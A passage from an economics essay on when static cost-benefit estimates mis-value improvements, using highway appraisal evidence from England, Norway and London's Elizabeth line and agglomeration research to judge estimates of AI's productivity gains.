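Congestion is an example of a wedge, a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it costs those who carry it out. Donaldson shows that, for small changes in a distorted economy, analysts can correct the static estimate by adding, for each distorted activity, the wedge multiplied by the change in that activity.

Suppose a factory sells machines for $120 that cost $100 to make. The buyer of the last machine values it at $120, so each extra sale creates $20 of value. If a new road lets the factory sell 1,000 more machines a year, society gains $20,000 a year on top of the transport savings. But if those sales come from a rival with the same costs and prices, the extra gain is zero. If they come from a rival that charges $130 for a machine that also costs $100, the extra gain becomes a loss of $10,000 a year.

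A wedge therefore makes a static estimate too low when the improvement expands activities that are too small, and too high when it expands activities that are too large, such as driving on a congested road.

Wedges may be large enough for this to matter. Baqaee's essay reports an estimate that eliminating markups, the gaps between prices and costs, would raise US TFP by about 20%, though the figure depends on how economists measure markups. He and Emmanuel Farhi also estimate that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2014 came from resources moving to better uses, mainly to firms with high markups, which had been too small. If that is right, reallocation is far from second-order in the US economy. The theorem does not establish whether AI would move resources in the same direction.

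Economists who study roads have found that the static estimate can fail even without congestion, taxes or market power. People choose where to live partly for reasons other than money, such as being near their parents. Someone may therefore stay in a poor town, where an extra $100 would mean more to them than to a similar person in a rich city. A road that shifts income towards the poor town raises total well-being by more than the transport savings, even though nobody made a mistake in choosing where to live.

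Donald, Fukui and Miyauchi (2026), in *Unpacking Aggregate Welfare in a Spatial Economy*, include this effect in a formula with five terms. The first is the static estimate. The others measure:

- shifts of consumption between places where an extra dollar is worth more or less;
- changes in the government's budget when people move;
- changes in agglomeration and congestion;
- redistribution between different kinds of household.

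For small improvements in US highways, the formula gives results that differ substantially from the static estimate. Differences in the value of an extra dollar explain about as much of the gap as congestion does, and the government's budget explains much less.

The result depends on judging welfare by adding up everyone's well-being, which a planner might not want to do. It also depends on existing taxes and transfers between places. If these were ideal, the four extra terms would cancel out, and the static estimate would again be exact for small changes. Given the two papers, I find it hard to call the static method either reliable or unreliable for roads in general. It ranks projects fairly well, but its error in the total depends on effects that many models leave out.

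### Large changes: the 5% example

Hulten's theorem applies to small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) extend it to large ones in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. They find that details the theorem ignores become important, especially the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between things when their relative costs change.

Take an activity that accounts for 5% of spending and becomes ten times cheaper. If the elasticity is σ and stays the same throughout, output rises by a factor of:

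[0.95 + 0.05 × 10^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, the activity and everything else are complements, so people need them together. The bracket is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.316, or 0.966. Raising it to the power −2 gives 1.072, so output rises by about 7%.

When σ is 2, people readily switch to whatever gets cheaper. The bracket is 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 and the power is 1, so output rises by 45%.

The formula divides by zero when σ is 1, but its value approaches 10^0.05, or 1.122, as σ approaches 1. Output therefore rises by about 12%, which is also what Hulten's formula gives if the analyst measures the productivity gain in logarithms and keeps the share at 5%.

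The results differ because the activity's share of spending changes as it gets cheaper, while the static estimate assumes that the share stays at 5%. Hulten's formula is right for each small cut in cost if it uses the share at that point. If σ is 0.5, people buy more of the activity but spend less on it, so its share falls from 5% to 1.6% and each further cut is worth less. If σ is 2, its share rises to 34% and each further cut is worth more.

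Smaller changes give the share less room to move:

| The activity's cost | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Hulten's formula) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls by 10% | 0.52% | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| halves | 3.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| falls by 90% | 7.2% | 12.2% | 45% |

With Acemoglu's inputs, where firms save 14.4% on 4.6% of the economy, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increases the estimate only from 0.69% to 0.77%. His critics cannot get a much larger estimate from substitution unless they also assume larger savings or more exposed tasks. Substitution matters much more when savings are as large as people expect from transformative AI.

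If σ is 0.5, there is also a limit to the gain. Output would rise by only 10.8% even if the activity became free, because everything else, which accounts for the other 95% of spending, still has to be paid for. If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no limit.

The static estimate can therefore be too high or too low, depending largely on whether people can easily replace other things with the activity that gets cheaper.

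### Why electricity is a misleading example

Critics of Hulten's theorem often point to electricity. Losing 80% of it would more or less stop the economy, but Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, once imagined economists explaining that the loss could not cost more than about 3% of output because electricity was only 4% of the economy. Elliott and Jackson (2025) quote the remark in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* and give another example. If productivity in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits fell by 5%, the long-run cost would be about $25 billion, as Hulten's formula predicts. In the short run, firms cannot find other suppliers, so 5% of the roughly $5 trillion of goods that contain the circuits might go unmade. That loss would be $250 billion, ten times the long-run cost.

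Both examples involve losing an input, whereas AI is expected to supply more of one. When an input is hard to replace, losing it greatly reduces output, but for the same reason, extra supplies of it are worth less than the formula suggests. A carmaker with 5% more chips cannot build 5% more cars without more steel, workers and other inputs.

In the 5% example with σ at 0.5, making the activity ten times cheaper raised output by 7%, against 12% by Hulten's formula. Making it ten times more expensive would lower output by 19%, against 11% by the formula. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. The same effects reduce gains, so that result does not support the claim that AI's benefits must be several times larger than the static estimate.

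Elliott and Jackson's short run is an extreme case in which firms cannot rearrange anything. Inputs become easier to replace as firms find new suppliers and designs, so a static estimate might be too high for the first few years of a technology and too low later, if firms learn to use the cheap input in place of others. This depends on how quickly firms reorganise, which is an empirical question.

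### New products and improving technology

Like the rule of a half, Hulten's formula cannot value a product that nobody could buy before. With no existing sales to multiply, it gives a gain of zero. The estimate is therefore always too low, though not necessarily by much. Suppose a new product ends up with 2% of all spending. Under the demand formula from the 5% example, its arrival is worth about 2% of output if σ is 2, but only about 0.5% if σ is 5, meaning that close substitutes already existed.

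Many new products also need a large investment before firms can sell the first unit. Baqaee explains that such fixed costs do not necessarily invalidate Hulten's theorem, which still holds for small improvements if the economy is efficient, including in which products firms choose to launch. But there is generally no reason to expect that choice to be efficient. A company that pays to develop a product usually captures only part of its value to buyers, so some worthwhile products never appear. If AI makes such products cheaper to develop, the gain could exceed the saving on development costs.

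The theorem also takes the productivity gain as given. If AI's saving on a task grows from 25% this year to 60% in five years, analysts can apply the formula again with updated savings and shares.

The problem is harder if the technology helps to improve itself. If cheaper AI leads firms to do more research, and that research makes AI cheaper still, the productivity gain depends on how the economy responds. An analyst can then no longer measure the gain first and apply a multiplier afterwards. Highway appraisal has no real equivalent, because heavier use of a road does not lead to better road technology.

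Donaldson suggests using the theory to check elaborate models. If a model without distortions predicts a large benefit, there must be either a large improvement to something people already spend a lot on or a large increase in the use of the improved thing. If a model gets a large benefit from a small direct saving, activities with large wedges must be growing. When a model implies that AI's true effect is ten times the static estimate, a reader can ask which of these it assumes and whether there is any evidence for it.

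### Why GDP can rise by more than welfare

A static appraisal and a later study of GDP can give different numbers without either being wrong. The most important reason is investment.

Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, pays 60% of it to workers and 40% to the owners of capital, and has $300 of machines and buildings. A new technology raises TFP by 1%, which is worth $1 a year. Once firms have invested enough to bring the return on capital back to its old level, GDP has risen by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67%. The extra 67 cents comes from $5 of additional capital.

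But people had to give up $5 of consumption to build that capital. If machines wear out at 8% a year, replacing them takes 40 of the 67 cents, leaving 27 cents a year. That is a 5.3% return on the $5, the same return savers were already getting and were only just willing to accept, so it only compensates them for waiting. The gain in welfare is still about $1 a year, although GDP has risen by $1.67.

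If a road appraisal reported a benefit of $1 and a study 20 years later found that GDP had risen by $1.67, the difference would therefore not show that the appraisal had missed anything. The same is true of the gap between Acemoglu's TFP and GDP figures. One exception is when taxes on profits discourage investment. Society then earns more on extra capital than investors do, so the extra investment is worth more than it costs. This is another wedge, and the net benefit from it is usually much smaller than the whole increase in GDP.

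Extra work has a similar effect. If higher wages lead people to work longer hours, GDP includes what they produce but not the leisure they give up. Baqaee notes that Hulten's result applies directly to GDP only if the amount of work stays the same, or if GDP also includes the value of leisure.

The gap can also widen when workers move. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 in a pleasant town, could earn $60,000 in a crowded city with higher rents, and finds the two equally attractive. A small road improvement is then enough to make the worker move. GDP rises by up to $10,000, but the worker is hardly better off than before. Donald and colleagues include a term for this in their formula for GDP but not in their formula for welfare.

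These differences matter when researchers compare appraisals with later outcomes, because most economy-wide studies measure output or income. Researchers have to subtract the cost of the extra capital and the value of the lost leisure from the measured gains, and add the benefits that GDP leaves out, such as shorter journeys to the beach.

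## How did highway appraisals compare with what happened after the roads opened?

The most direct check on an appraisal is to count the cars and time the journeys after the road opens, then repeat the original calculation with those figures. Both estimates then measure welfare in the same way, so there is no need to convert between welfare and GDP. Such checks are rare, and the files behind the original forecast are sometimes missing. England has a long series of these checks, and Norway has a smaller one.

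### England and Norway

National Highways, formerly Highways England, is the state-owned company that runs England's motorways and main roads, and it has evaluated its large schemes after they open since 2002. Its *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes* (2019) covers 85 schemes that opened between 2002 and 2014. Evaluators assessed 72 of them five years after opening and the other 13 after one year, then used what they observed to re-estimate the benefits over each road's whole life.

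For 81 of the schemes, planners had forecast journey-time benefits worth £32.7 billion. The re-estimate was £23.0 billion, about 30% less.

The total depends on how much time each driver saves and how many drivers there are. On the schemes with detailed enough forecasts (between 21 and 29, depending on the time of day), drivers saved about three minutes in the morning and evening peaks, roughly as forecast. In the evening peak, two thirds of the schemes saved drivers more time than forecast.

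Only 59% of schemes carried traffic within 15% of the forecast, and planners overestimated traffic more often than they underestimated it. The most common reason, which affected 21 schemes, was that overall traffic grew more slowly than planners had assumed. British traffic rose by 8% between 2000 and 2007, fell after the 2008 recession and did not start to recover until 2013. Highways England says slow traffic growth is the likely cause of the £9.7 billion shortfall, but it is not certain because it could compare time savings on so few schemes.

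An AI estimate would make the same kind of mistake if it got the saving on each task right but misjudged how many tasks firms would use AI for. The English planners had failed to foresee a recession, so a better model of networks or cities would not have helped them.

The forecast benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by cost) was too optimistic for 60 schemes. The roads were still good value on average, producing £29.2 billion of benefits at a cost of about £10.1 billion, or roughly £2.90 for every pound spent. About £5.1 billion of the benefits came from fewer crashes, which may be too high. Crashes were becoming rarer across the country anyway, and when Highways England began to allow for this trend more carefully, it tended to find smaller gains. Without any safety benefits, the schemes would have returned about £2.40 per pound.

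Norwegian planners, by contrast, underestimated the value of new roads. Odeck and Kjerkreit (2019), in *The accuracy of benefit-cost analyses (BCAs) in transportation*, repeated the appraisals of 27 road projects that had been open for at least five years. The original appraisals had understated net present value (discounted benefits minus discounted costs) by 50% on average. Construction cost 5% more than planned, but planners had also underestimated traffic and its growth, which had a larger effect on net present value.

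The 50% understatement of net value can come from a much smaller error in benefits. Suppose a road costs $100 million and planners expect benefits of $120 million, for a net value of $20 million. If the benefits turn out to be $140 million, the net value is $40 million, so the planners understated the net value by half but the benefits by only a seventh. Odeck and Kjerkreit put the error per dollar invested at "a mere 0.14% points", which probably means 14 cents, and conclude that Norwegian appraisals perform fairly well.

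So traffic forecasts explain most of the error in both countries, but that does not entirely answer the critics' complaint. Norwegian traffic may have exceeded the forecast because incomes rose, which would be an ordinary forecasting error. It may also have done so because the new roads drew firms and families to places they would otherwise have avoided, which is the kind of response the critics say static methods miss.

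### The largest database, and what it can show

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. On average, roads cost 24% more than planners had estimated, after inflation. Estimates of the roads' benefits were "fairly accurate". Railways cost 40% more than estimated and carried a third fewer passengers than expected.

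The average figures for roads do not support conclusions as severe as those of Flyvbjerg and Bester, who argue that appraisals typically overstate benefit-cost ratios by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project, and that cost-benefit analysis as practised is worse than worthless. If a road costs 24% more than planned and delivers the benefits forecast, the appraisal overstated the ratio by 24%.

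The sample may make planners look more accurate than they are, since owners of failed projects often withhold their data. It also includes only projects that were built. If governments choose the projects with the best forecasts, they will choose many whose forecasts were too optimistic, even when every planner is honest. AI was not chosen over a rival technology because of Acemoglu's estimate, so AI estimates need not share this bias.

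Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, objects that one cannot tell from the data whether the projects did harm. The database has forecast and actual figures for each project's construction cost and first-year number of users, but no figure for what a trip is worth to the person making it. A road can cost more and carry fewer cars than planned and still be worth much more than it cost.

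Suppose planners expect a road to cost $100 million and to produce benefits of $10 million a year for 25 years. At a discount rate of 4%, those benefits are worth $156 million today. If the road costs 24% more than expected, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 1.56 to 1.26, and the road is still worth building.

Välilä also ran 1,000 simulations of a project with the database's average errors, varying the expected first-year benefit between 10% and 50% of the construction cost and the discount rate between 4% and 10%. The net value was positive in 87.5% of the runs. That range of benefits is generous for a road. The English schemes returned £2.90 per pound, which over 60 years at a discount rate of 3.5% is equivalent to a steady annual benefit of about 12% of the cost, near the bottom of the range. Välilä also works for the European Investment Bank, which lends money for projects like these.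 But his main point, that a forecast error is not a measure of welfare, is right and does not depend on the simulation.

The official cost estimate for the Interstate highways, America's best-known cost overrun, rose nearly fivefold, from about $27 billion when Congress approved them in 1956 to $128.9 billion in the final estimate in 1991. Consumer prices also rose about fivefold over that period. Inflation explains much of the increase but not all of it, because builders did much of the work in the 1960s and 1970s, when a dollar bought more than it did in 1991. Congress also added mileage, and engineers built to higher standards than the 1956 figure allowed for. The 1991 total therefore partly reflects a bigger and better system, and the ratio of the two estimates does not measure how wrong the first one was.

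### Smart motorways and local roads

The English record has become worse since the 2019 review, mainly because of smart motorways. These motorways have electronic signs and variable speed limits, and many use the hard shoulder (the strip for broken-down vehicles) as a traffic lane, either permanently or at busy times. On 5 February 2026 the government published 16 evaluations of them, some of which National Highways had finished in 2023.

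Eleven of the evaluations examined a scheme five years after it opened. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates National Highways, found that eight of the eleven schemes were not on track to deliver the value for money that planners had forecast. ORR's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* for the year to March 2026 reports similar results from eight recent evaluations of other kinds of road scheme.

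Three of National Highways' smart-motorway evaluations show how much the results vary. *M25 junctions 23 to 27 all lane running five-year post-opening project evaluation* covers 16 miles of the motorway around London, where the hard shoulder became a permanent lane. *M62 junctions 25 to 30 smart motorway five-year post-opening project evaluation* covers a road in northern England where drivers may use the hard shoulder only at busy times. *M25 junctions 16 to 23 five-year post-opening project evaluation* covers a stretch that engineers widened without removing the hard shoulder. All the money figures are for 60 years.

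| Stretch | Journey-time benefits, forecast | Journey-time benefits, re-estimated after five years | Value for money if trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| M25, junctions 16 to 23 | £2,264 million | £2,042 million | High |
| M25, junctions 23 to 27 | £1,003 million | £11 million | Very poor |
| M62, junctions 25 to 30 | £1,164 million | a loss of £34 million | Low |

The widened stretch of the M25 came close to its forecast. Anti-clockwise drivers saved 19 minutes on average in the morning peak, and construction cost £634 million instead of £771 million.

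Between junctions 23 and 27, traffic grew by 22% from 2012 to 2019, compared with 12% on National Highways' motorways generally, but planners had forecast more growth. Journeys took about as long as before, or slightly longer. National Highways blames the 2008 recession, which came after the forecasts, and queues from nearby junctions that backed up onto the motorway. It also says it was cautious in estimating how bad the old three-lane road would have become. A more pessimistic estimate would have shown a larger benefit from the new road.

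On the M62, traffic rose by 12% and journeys became slightly slower, partly because the speed limit drops to 60 miles an hour when the hard shoulder is open. Journeys also became more predictable. National Highways values this improvement at £300 million, slightly more than it had forecast, and it is the main reason the scheme has any positive value.

The gaps in the table are large, but the two columns do not cover the same roads. The forecasts include time saved on surrounding roads, where planners expected traffic to fall, while the re-estimates cover only the motorway itself. A footnote in the M62 evaluation compares forecast and outcome on the improved stretch alone, for the fifth year only. Planners had expected a gain of £0.9 million, and the evaluators found a loss of about £1 million. The forecast for that stretch was wrong, but the other £1.2 billion or so must be benefits that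 planners expected on other roads or in later years, which the evaluators did not measure.

Some of those benefits may be real. Northbound traffic on one main road near the widened part of the M25, the A405 at Chiswell Green, fell from 24,700 vehicles a day to 13,400. Drivers who still use the A405 have presumably gained, but the re-estimate leaves them out. The evidence from the M62 area is weaker, because traffic on local roads there grew almost as fast as on the motorway.

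Transport Action Network's *Smart motorway POPE findings* (2026), a table from a transport campaign group, totals the results for all eleven schemes. Planners forecast £9.8 billion of journey-time benefits, and the re-estimates come to £1.95 billion. All of that net benefit comes from the widened M25, as the other ten schemes together show a loss of £88 million. Only one scheme, on the M3, beat its forecast, with £309 million against £289 million. ORR counts just six of the eleven as falling short on journey times, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The totals also mix forecasts for a wide area with results for the motorway alone, so the true shortfall could be much smaller than the 80% they imply.

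More disappointing results are likely. According to National Highways' *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet*, planners appraised many of the projects due for evaluation in 2026 using national traffic forecasts that were replaced in 2022.

Local authorities' schemes seem to have done better. The Department for Transport's *Local Authority Major Schemes Meta-evaluation report 2025* (2026) covers 36 road, bus and tram schemes that cost £1.96 billion, but only ten of them reported value for money after opening. The median benefit-cost ratio for those ten was 5.2, compared with a forecast of 6.4. Seven ratios were lower than forecast, two were higher and one was the same. Excluding one extreme case, benefits were on average 13% lower than forecast and costs 6% higher.

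The extreme case is a bridge in Portsmouth, whose ratio rose from 114 to 258. That ratio means very little because it divides a large benefit by a small net cost. Repairing the bridge cost only £1.6 million more than removing it would have. The department rates the strength of this evidence as medium to low. The ten schemes used different methods, most of them scaled the old forecast to match a few years of data, and the pandemic disrupted traffic during some of the evaluations.

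### Induced traffic

Building or widening a road can also lead people to make trips they would not otherwise have made, which is called induced traffic. Drivers who switch from a parallel route do not count. English planners expected induced traffic on 41% of the schemes whose appraisals Highways England reviewed, and evaluators saw it on 24% of those they checked. They attributed the extra traffic on the other schemes to general growth or to drivers changing their route.

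The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner reached a much stronger conclusion in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011). They found that driving on Interstate highways in American metropolitan areas rises about one for one with capacity, so a city with 10% more lane-miles of Interstate ends up with about 10% more driving on them.

Governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, which makes it hard to tell how much traffic the roads themselves cause. To address this, Duranton and Turner used differences in road supply that originated long before the traffic, such as those created by a 1947 plan for the Interstates and by the railway routes of 1898. They found that the extra driving comes mostly from residents who drive more, commercial vehicles and people who move to the area, and less from traffic that shifts from other roads.

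The English and American results conflict less than they seem to. English evaluators watch one corridor for up to five years, while Duranton and Turner compare whole cities over two decades, which gives people time to change jobs and move house. The English evaluators also judge a scheme's traffic against the growth on other roads, so they would miss any of that growth that new roads caused. Duranton and Turner's result, however, is for urban Interstates, many of them congested. A bypass around a quiet town may attract few new trips, because congestion was not deterring people from travelling there.

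If driving grows in step with capacity, trips end up about as slow as before. The rule of a half then gives a benefit of zero, because a trip takes no less time or money. Whether zero is the right answer depends on what would have happened without the road.

Suppose a city adds a lane to a road where a journey takes 30 minutes, and ten years later the journey takes 30 minutes again. If it would also have taken 30 minutes on the old road, drivers have saved no time, and the new trips are worth little more than the time and money people spend on them. But if the city was growing and the journey would have taken 40 minutes on the old road, the new lane saves every driver ten minutes. The M25 between junctions 23 and 27 is an example. Drivers there are no faster than they were in 2012, and the scheme's whole £11 million benefit depends on an estimate of how slow the road would have become with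 three lanes.

Induced traffic therefore gives little reason to think that appraisals miss large gains. As in the bypass example, extra trips on a congested road use up the time savings that make up most of the benefit. Gains from people moving house or changing jobs would have to appear somewhere other than in journey times.

### The same sum with real traffic

National Highways now evaluates a major scheme three years after it opens, following its *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026). Evaluators measure how long journeys take, estimate how long they would have taken without the scheme, and multiply the difference by the number of vehicles, applying the rule of a half to new traffic. They then value the hours saved at the government's standard rates and extend the result over 60 years.

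Evaluators can extend the opening-year benefit to later years by assuming standard traffic growth, assuming the benefit stays constant, or following the shape of the original forecast. With the last method, if drivers saved 70% of the forecast hours in the opening year, evaluators credit the road with 70% of the forecast in every later year. If the appraisal was wrong about traffic growth in year 20, the evaluation then repeats the error.

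The £23.0 billion figure for the English schemes of 2002 to 2014 may be somewhat too low. Until 2023 the company compared journey times before and after a scheme without explicitly estimating how they would have changed if it had not been built, so the results leave out any delay that the road prevented.

All of these checks use the appraisal's own definition of a benefit, so they can show whether planners expected too many or too few cars, but not whether the appraisal left out a kind of benefit. National Highways is still piloting ways to measure effects on the wider economy. For now, it tells evaluators to pay particular attention to impacts without a money value when a scheme's benefit-cost ratio is within 0.1 of the line between two value-for-money categories, on the grounds that such impacts are unlikely to move the ratio by more than that. For a road that cost £100 million, a change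 of 0.1 equals £10 million in benefits. The guidance therefore assumes that the missing benefits are usually small, while critics argue that they can be much larger.

The other evidence doesn't reliably measure wider benefits either. Flyvbjerg and Bester's database counts users in the first year, and they argue that any wider benefits must be roughly proportional to use. If so, wider benefits would make every road more valuable without changing the percentage error in its forecast. The English local authorities did look at their local economies, and 69% of the 32 that reported on this saw positive trends, such as more businesses, jobs or homes. But most of them had no estimate of what would have happened without the scheme. Even for the tram schemes, which had the best evidence, evaluators did not properly check whether the new business had moved from elsewhere.

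Suppose a town's bypass carries exactly the 12,000 trips a day that planners forecast and saves six minutes on each. Evaluators repeat the appraisal's calculation and get the same benefit, $22,000 a day. But the town has also grown, and firms there that never send a vehicle over the bypass have become more productive because they can hire from a larger pool of workers. If that is worth another $5,000 a day, the appraisal and the evaluation both omit it and still match. Evaluators would have to study wages and output as well as traffic to find it.

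## How much do gains from denser cities and larger labour markets add to a road's benefits?

Economists attribute productivity gains like those in the bypass town to sharing, matching and learning. Firms that are close together can share specialised suppliers that need many customers to survive, such as a workshop that repairs only one kind of machine. Employers with more applicants are more likely to find one who suits the job, and workers with more employers in reach are more likely to find work that uses their skills. People also learn from their colleagues and take that knowledge to their next job.

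An engineer who starts commuting to the next town considers the pay and the journey, but not the benefit to other firms there, which may later hire the engineer or learn from them. The rule of a half therefore leaves that benefit out. According to the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A2.4 Appraisal of Productivity Impacts* (2024), all of this productivity gain is additional to travellers' benefits.

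### Effective density

The bypass does not add any jobs to the town, but it brings more jobs within easy reach. Appraisers measure this with effective density, which the British ministry now calls access to economic mass. For any one place it is:

effective density = the sum, over all places, of (jobs there ÷ g^α)

Here g is the cost of travelling there, in time and money, and α determines how quickly a job's weight falls as that cost rises. With the ministry's average α of 1.655, a job 40 minutes away counts about a tenth as much as one ten minutes away.

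Suppose the town has 20,000 jobs, typically ten minutes' drive from one another, and a city with 40,000 jobs is 40 minutes away. If the bypass cuts the drive to the city to 34 minutes, the town's effective density rises by about 5%, although nobody has moved. The gain in productivity is:

change in productivity = elasticity × ln(new density ÷ old density)

The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which productivity rises when density rises by 1%. If it is 0.04, the gain is 0.04 × ln(1.05), or about 0.2%. At $50,000 of output per job, the town produces $1 billion a year, so 0.2% is worth $2 million a year, or about $5,500 a day. Travellers gain $22,000 a day from the bypass, so the productivity gain adds about a quarter to the benefits. Firms in the city would also gain a little, because the town's workers are now closer to them.

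British appraisers make this calculation separately for each industry and district. They use only the costs of commuting and business trips, because they assume that leisure trips do not raise productivity.

### How large is the elasticity?

The ministry's average elasticity is 0.043, which means that doubling a place's effective density would raise its productivity by 3%. The figure comes from *The spatial decay of agglomeration economies* (Graham, Gibbons and Martin, 2010), which used data on British firms to estimate elasticities of about 0.02 for manufacturing and consumer services, 0.03 for construction and 0.08 for business services. By this measure, a quicker route into a financial district is worth more than the same improvement between two factory towns.

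Research elsewhere gives similar results, with pooled evidence from 295 studies in 54 countries pointing to an elasticity between 0.027 and 0.064. Studies that control for more factors tend to give smaller estimates. The freight model that Allen and colleagues applied to the Interstates uses about 0.1, which is above that range.

One reason for the differences is that able people tend to move to big cities. Suppose a city is twice as dense as a town and its workers earn 6% more. If density caused the whole gap, the elasticity of wages with respect to density would be 0.084. But if half the gap exists because the city has attracted people who would earn more anywhere, the elasticity is only 0.043, and a road that brings the town closer to the city will produce only half the expected gain. Pierre-Philippe Combes, Gilles Duranton and Laurent Gobillon followed individual French workers in *Spatial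 wage disparities: Sorting matters!* (2008) and found that the workers' skills explained a large part of the wage differences between places.

Comparing only people with the same education does not solve the problem. Leknes, Rattso and Stokke (2025), in *Intangible capital and agglomeration economies*, find that able workers at every level of education sort into large cities, mainly in industries that depend on assets such as software and databases.

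Productivity can also cause density, because people and transport links go to places that were already productive. Hörcher and Graham, in *A quantitative urban model for transport appraisal* (2026), deal with this by using London's population patterns from as early as 1861, which influence where people work now but probably not how productive a modern bank is. They still get an elasticity of 0.142 for London, more than three times the national figure. It is 0.175 in the inner half of the city and 0.081 in the outer half. They use average wages and property prices in each neighbourhood, which don't measure workers' ability, so sorting by ability may explain part of the difference.

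### The tax on a better job

*Evaluating Urban Transport Improvements* (Venables, 2007) adds the productivity gain to a formal cost-benefit calculation, along with a second omitted benefit, from income tax. In this model, a cheaper journey draws more workers into the city. The newcomers make everyone there more productive, and they pay more tax because city jobs pay better.

Suppose a worker could earn $10,000 a year more in the city and would pay 40% tax on the extra. The worker keeps $6,000, so the job is not worth taking if commuting costs $6,200 a year in time and money. A new road cuts that cost to $5,800, so the worker takes the job and is $200 better off. An appraiser who adds up only the gains to travellers counts the $200 but misses the $4,000 in extra tax, which pays for services or lowers other people's taxes.

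For this commuter, the omitted tax is 20 times the benefit counted, but most people who use a new road already have the job they want. If the bypass led 100 people to change jobs in this way, the omitted tax would be $400,000 a year, about 5% of the $8 million a year that travellers gain.

The same wedge can reduce the benefit. If a faster road lets people take more pleasant, lower-paid jobs in the suburbs, tax revenue falls. And if the city employer would otherwise have hired somebody else on the same terms, the government would have collected most of the $4,000 anyway.

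### What British appraisers add

Agglomeration is usually the largest of the wider impacts in British appraisals. The ministry says that, where it is relevant, it generally equals 10% to 30% of the benefits to travellers. The ministry expects it mainly on schemes in or near large centres of employment, so a road between two small towns may have none.

The gain also takes time to build up. Better matching can start as soon as the road opens, but learning is slower, so appraisers count half the gain in the first year and phase in the rest over ten years. The bypass town's gain of $2 million a year would start at $1 million.

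Appraisers add a separate allowance to the benefits of business travel to account for firms with market power, like the factory that sold machines for more than they cost to make. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* notice announced an increase in this allowance from 10% to 13.4%.

Adding these items risks counting the same gain twice. A worker who takes a better-matched job because the commute is shorter is more productive, but the rule of a half already counts the part of the higher wage that the worker keeps. Jonas Eliasson examines this overlap in *How "wide" are the "wider economic impacts"?* (2015). The ministry tries to limit it by estimating its elasticities from straight-line distances instead of travel times, partly because travellers' benefits already include the gain from less congestion.

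But the official estimates may also omit some gains. Venables's *Expanding cities and connecting cities* describes how a better link between two cities could let each specialise, one in finance, say, and the other in engineering. If an industry becomes more productive as it grows in one place, both cities gain. The official method uses a single elasticity for all kinds of clustering, and an appraiser who expects specialisation to matter more can report the extra gain only as a sensitivity test.

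### Are the gains moved from elsewhere?

The main objection is that a place usually becomes denser by taking workers and firms from other places, which become less dense and less productive.

Suppose 1,000 workers move to the bypass town, where output per worker is $50,000 and the elasticity is 0.04. They raise everyone else's output by 0.04 × $50,000 × 1,000, or $2 million a year. The size of the town does not matter, because in a larger town the newcomers raise density by a smaller percentage but more people benefit. If the workers came from a place with the same output per worker, that place loses $2 million and the country gains nothing. If they came from a place where output per worker was $40,000, that place loses $1.6 million and the country gains $400,000.

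Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti tested this on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams, roads and other infrastructure in a poor part of the American South from the 1930s. In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014), they compared the region with others where similar authorities were proposed but Congress never approved them. Farm employment rose during the subsidies and then fell back, but manufacturing employment kept growing long after they ended, as one would expect if factories attract other factories.

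Kline and Moretti estimate that the infrastructure's direct effect on national manufacturing productivity was worth more than the programme cost. Losses elsewhere offset the agglomeration gains in the valley. The programme transformed the region, but the national gain came from the direct effect, which is the part a static appraisal is meant to count.

The offset depends on the elasticity being about the same everywhere. If a place had to reach some threshold before its industries grew rapidly, moving firms there could raise national output. The British panel considered this tipping-point argument, but Kline and Moretti found no clear evidence of such a threshold in American manufacturing.

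Their result still allows some agglomeration gains from a road. When the bypass brings the town and the city closer together, both become effectively denser without either losing people. The British ministry therefore counts this part of the gain as national. Analysts who also count the effect of firms moving have to include the productivity lost in the places the firms leave.

### Crossrail

Crossrail, a railway under central London that opened in 2022 as the Elizabeth line, is the standard example of a project with large wider impacts. In 2005 the ministry put the benefits to travellers at £12.8 billion. It added £3.1 billion for agglomeration, £3.6 billion for extra tax and £0.5 billion for imperfect competition, which raised the total by 56%. It also expected moves to better-paid jobs to add £10.8 billion to GDP, but counted only the extra tax as a benefit, because workers' own gains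 were already included in the benefits to travellers.

Another appraisal two years later estimated agglomeration alone at 53% to 72.5% of travellers' benefits, or £6.8 billion to £9.3 billion. The estimate had at least doubled before construction began.

Hörcher and Graham built a general equilibrium model of London with 983 neighbourhoods and compared its results for the Elizabeth line with those of the usual method. The figures are in millions of pounds a day, and the ranges depend on whether every commuter's time has the same value.

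| Method | Travellers' benefits | Productivity gain | Other effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, nobody moves | 0.75 to 0.83 | 1.77 | almost nil | 2.52 to 2.60 |
| Usual method, people and firms move | 0.94 to 1.08 | 0.84 | almost nil | 1.78 to 1.92 |
| General equilibrium | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.18 | 2.33 |

Travellers' benefits are only about a third of the general equilibrium total, so an appraisal that counted nothing else would be much too low. Once analysts add the standard agglomeration term, the simple method gives about 10% more than the full model if nobody moves. Relocation reduces the productivity gain by about a quarter, mainly because some jobs leave central London for cheaper sites along the line. In Tennessee, relocation cancelled the gain.

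These results depend on the high London elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.044, the usual method gives a productivity gain of 54% to 62% of travellers' benefits, close to the 2007 appraisal's figure. The gain is also uncertain, and at the low end of its 95% confidence range it is less than half of travellers' benefits. The model leaves out congestion and all journeys except commuting.

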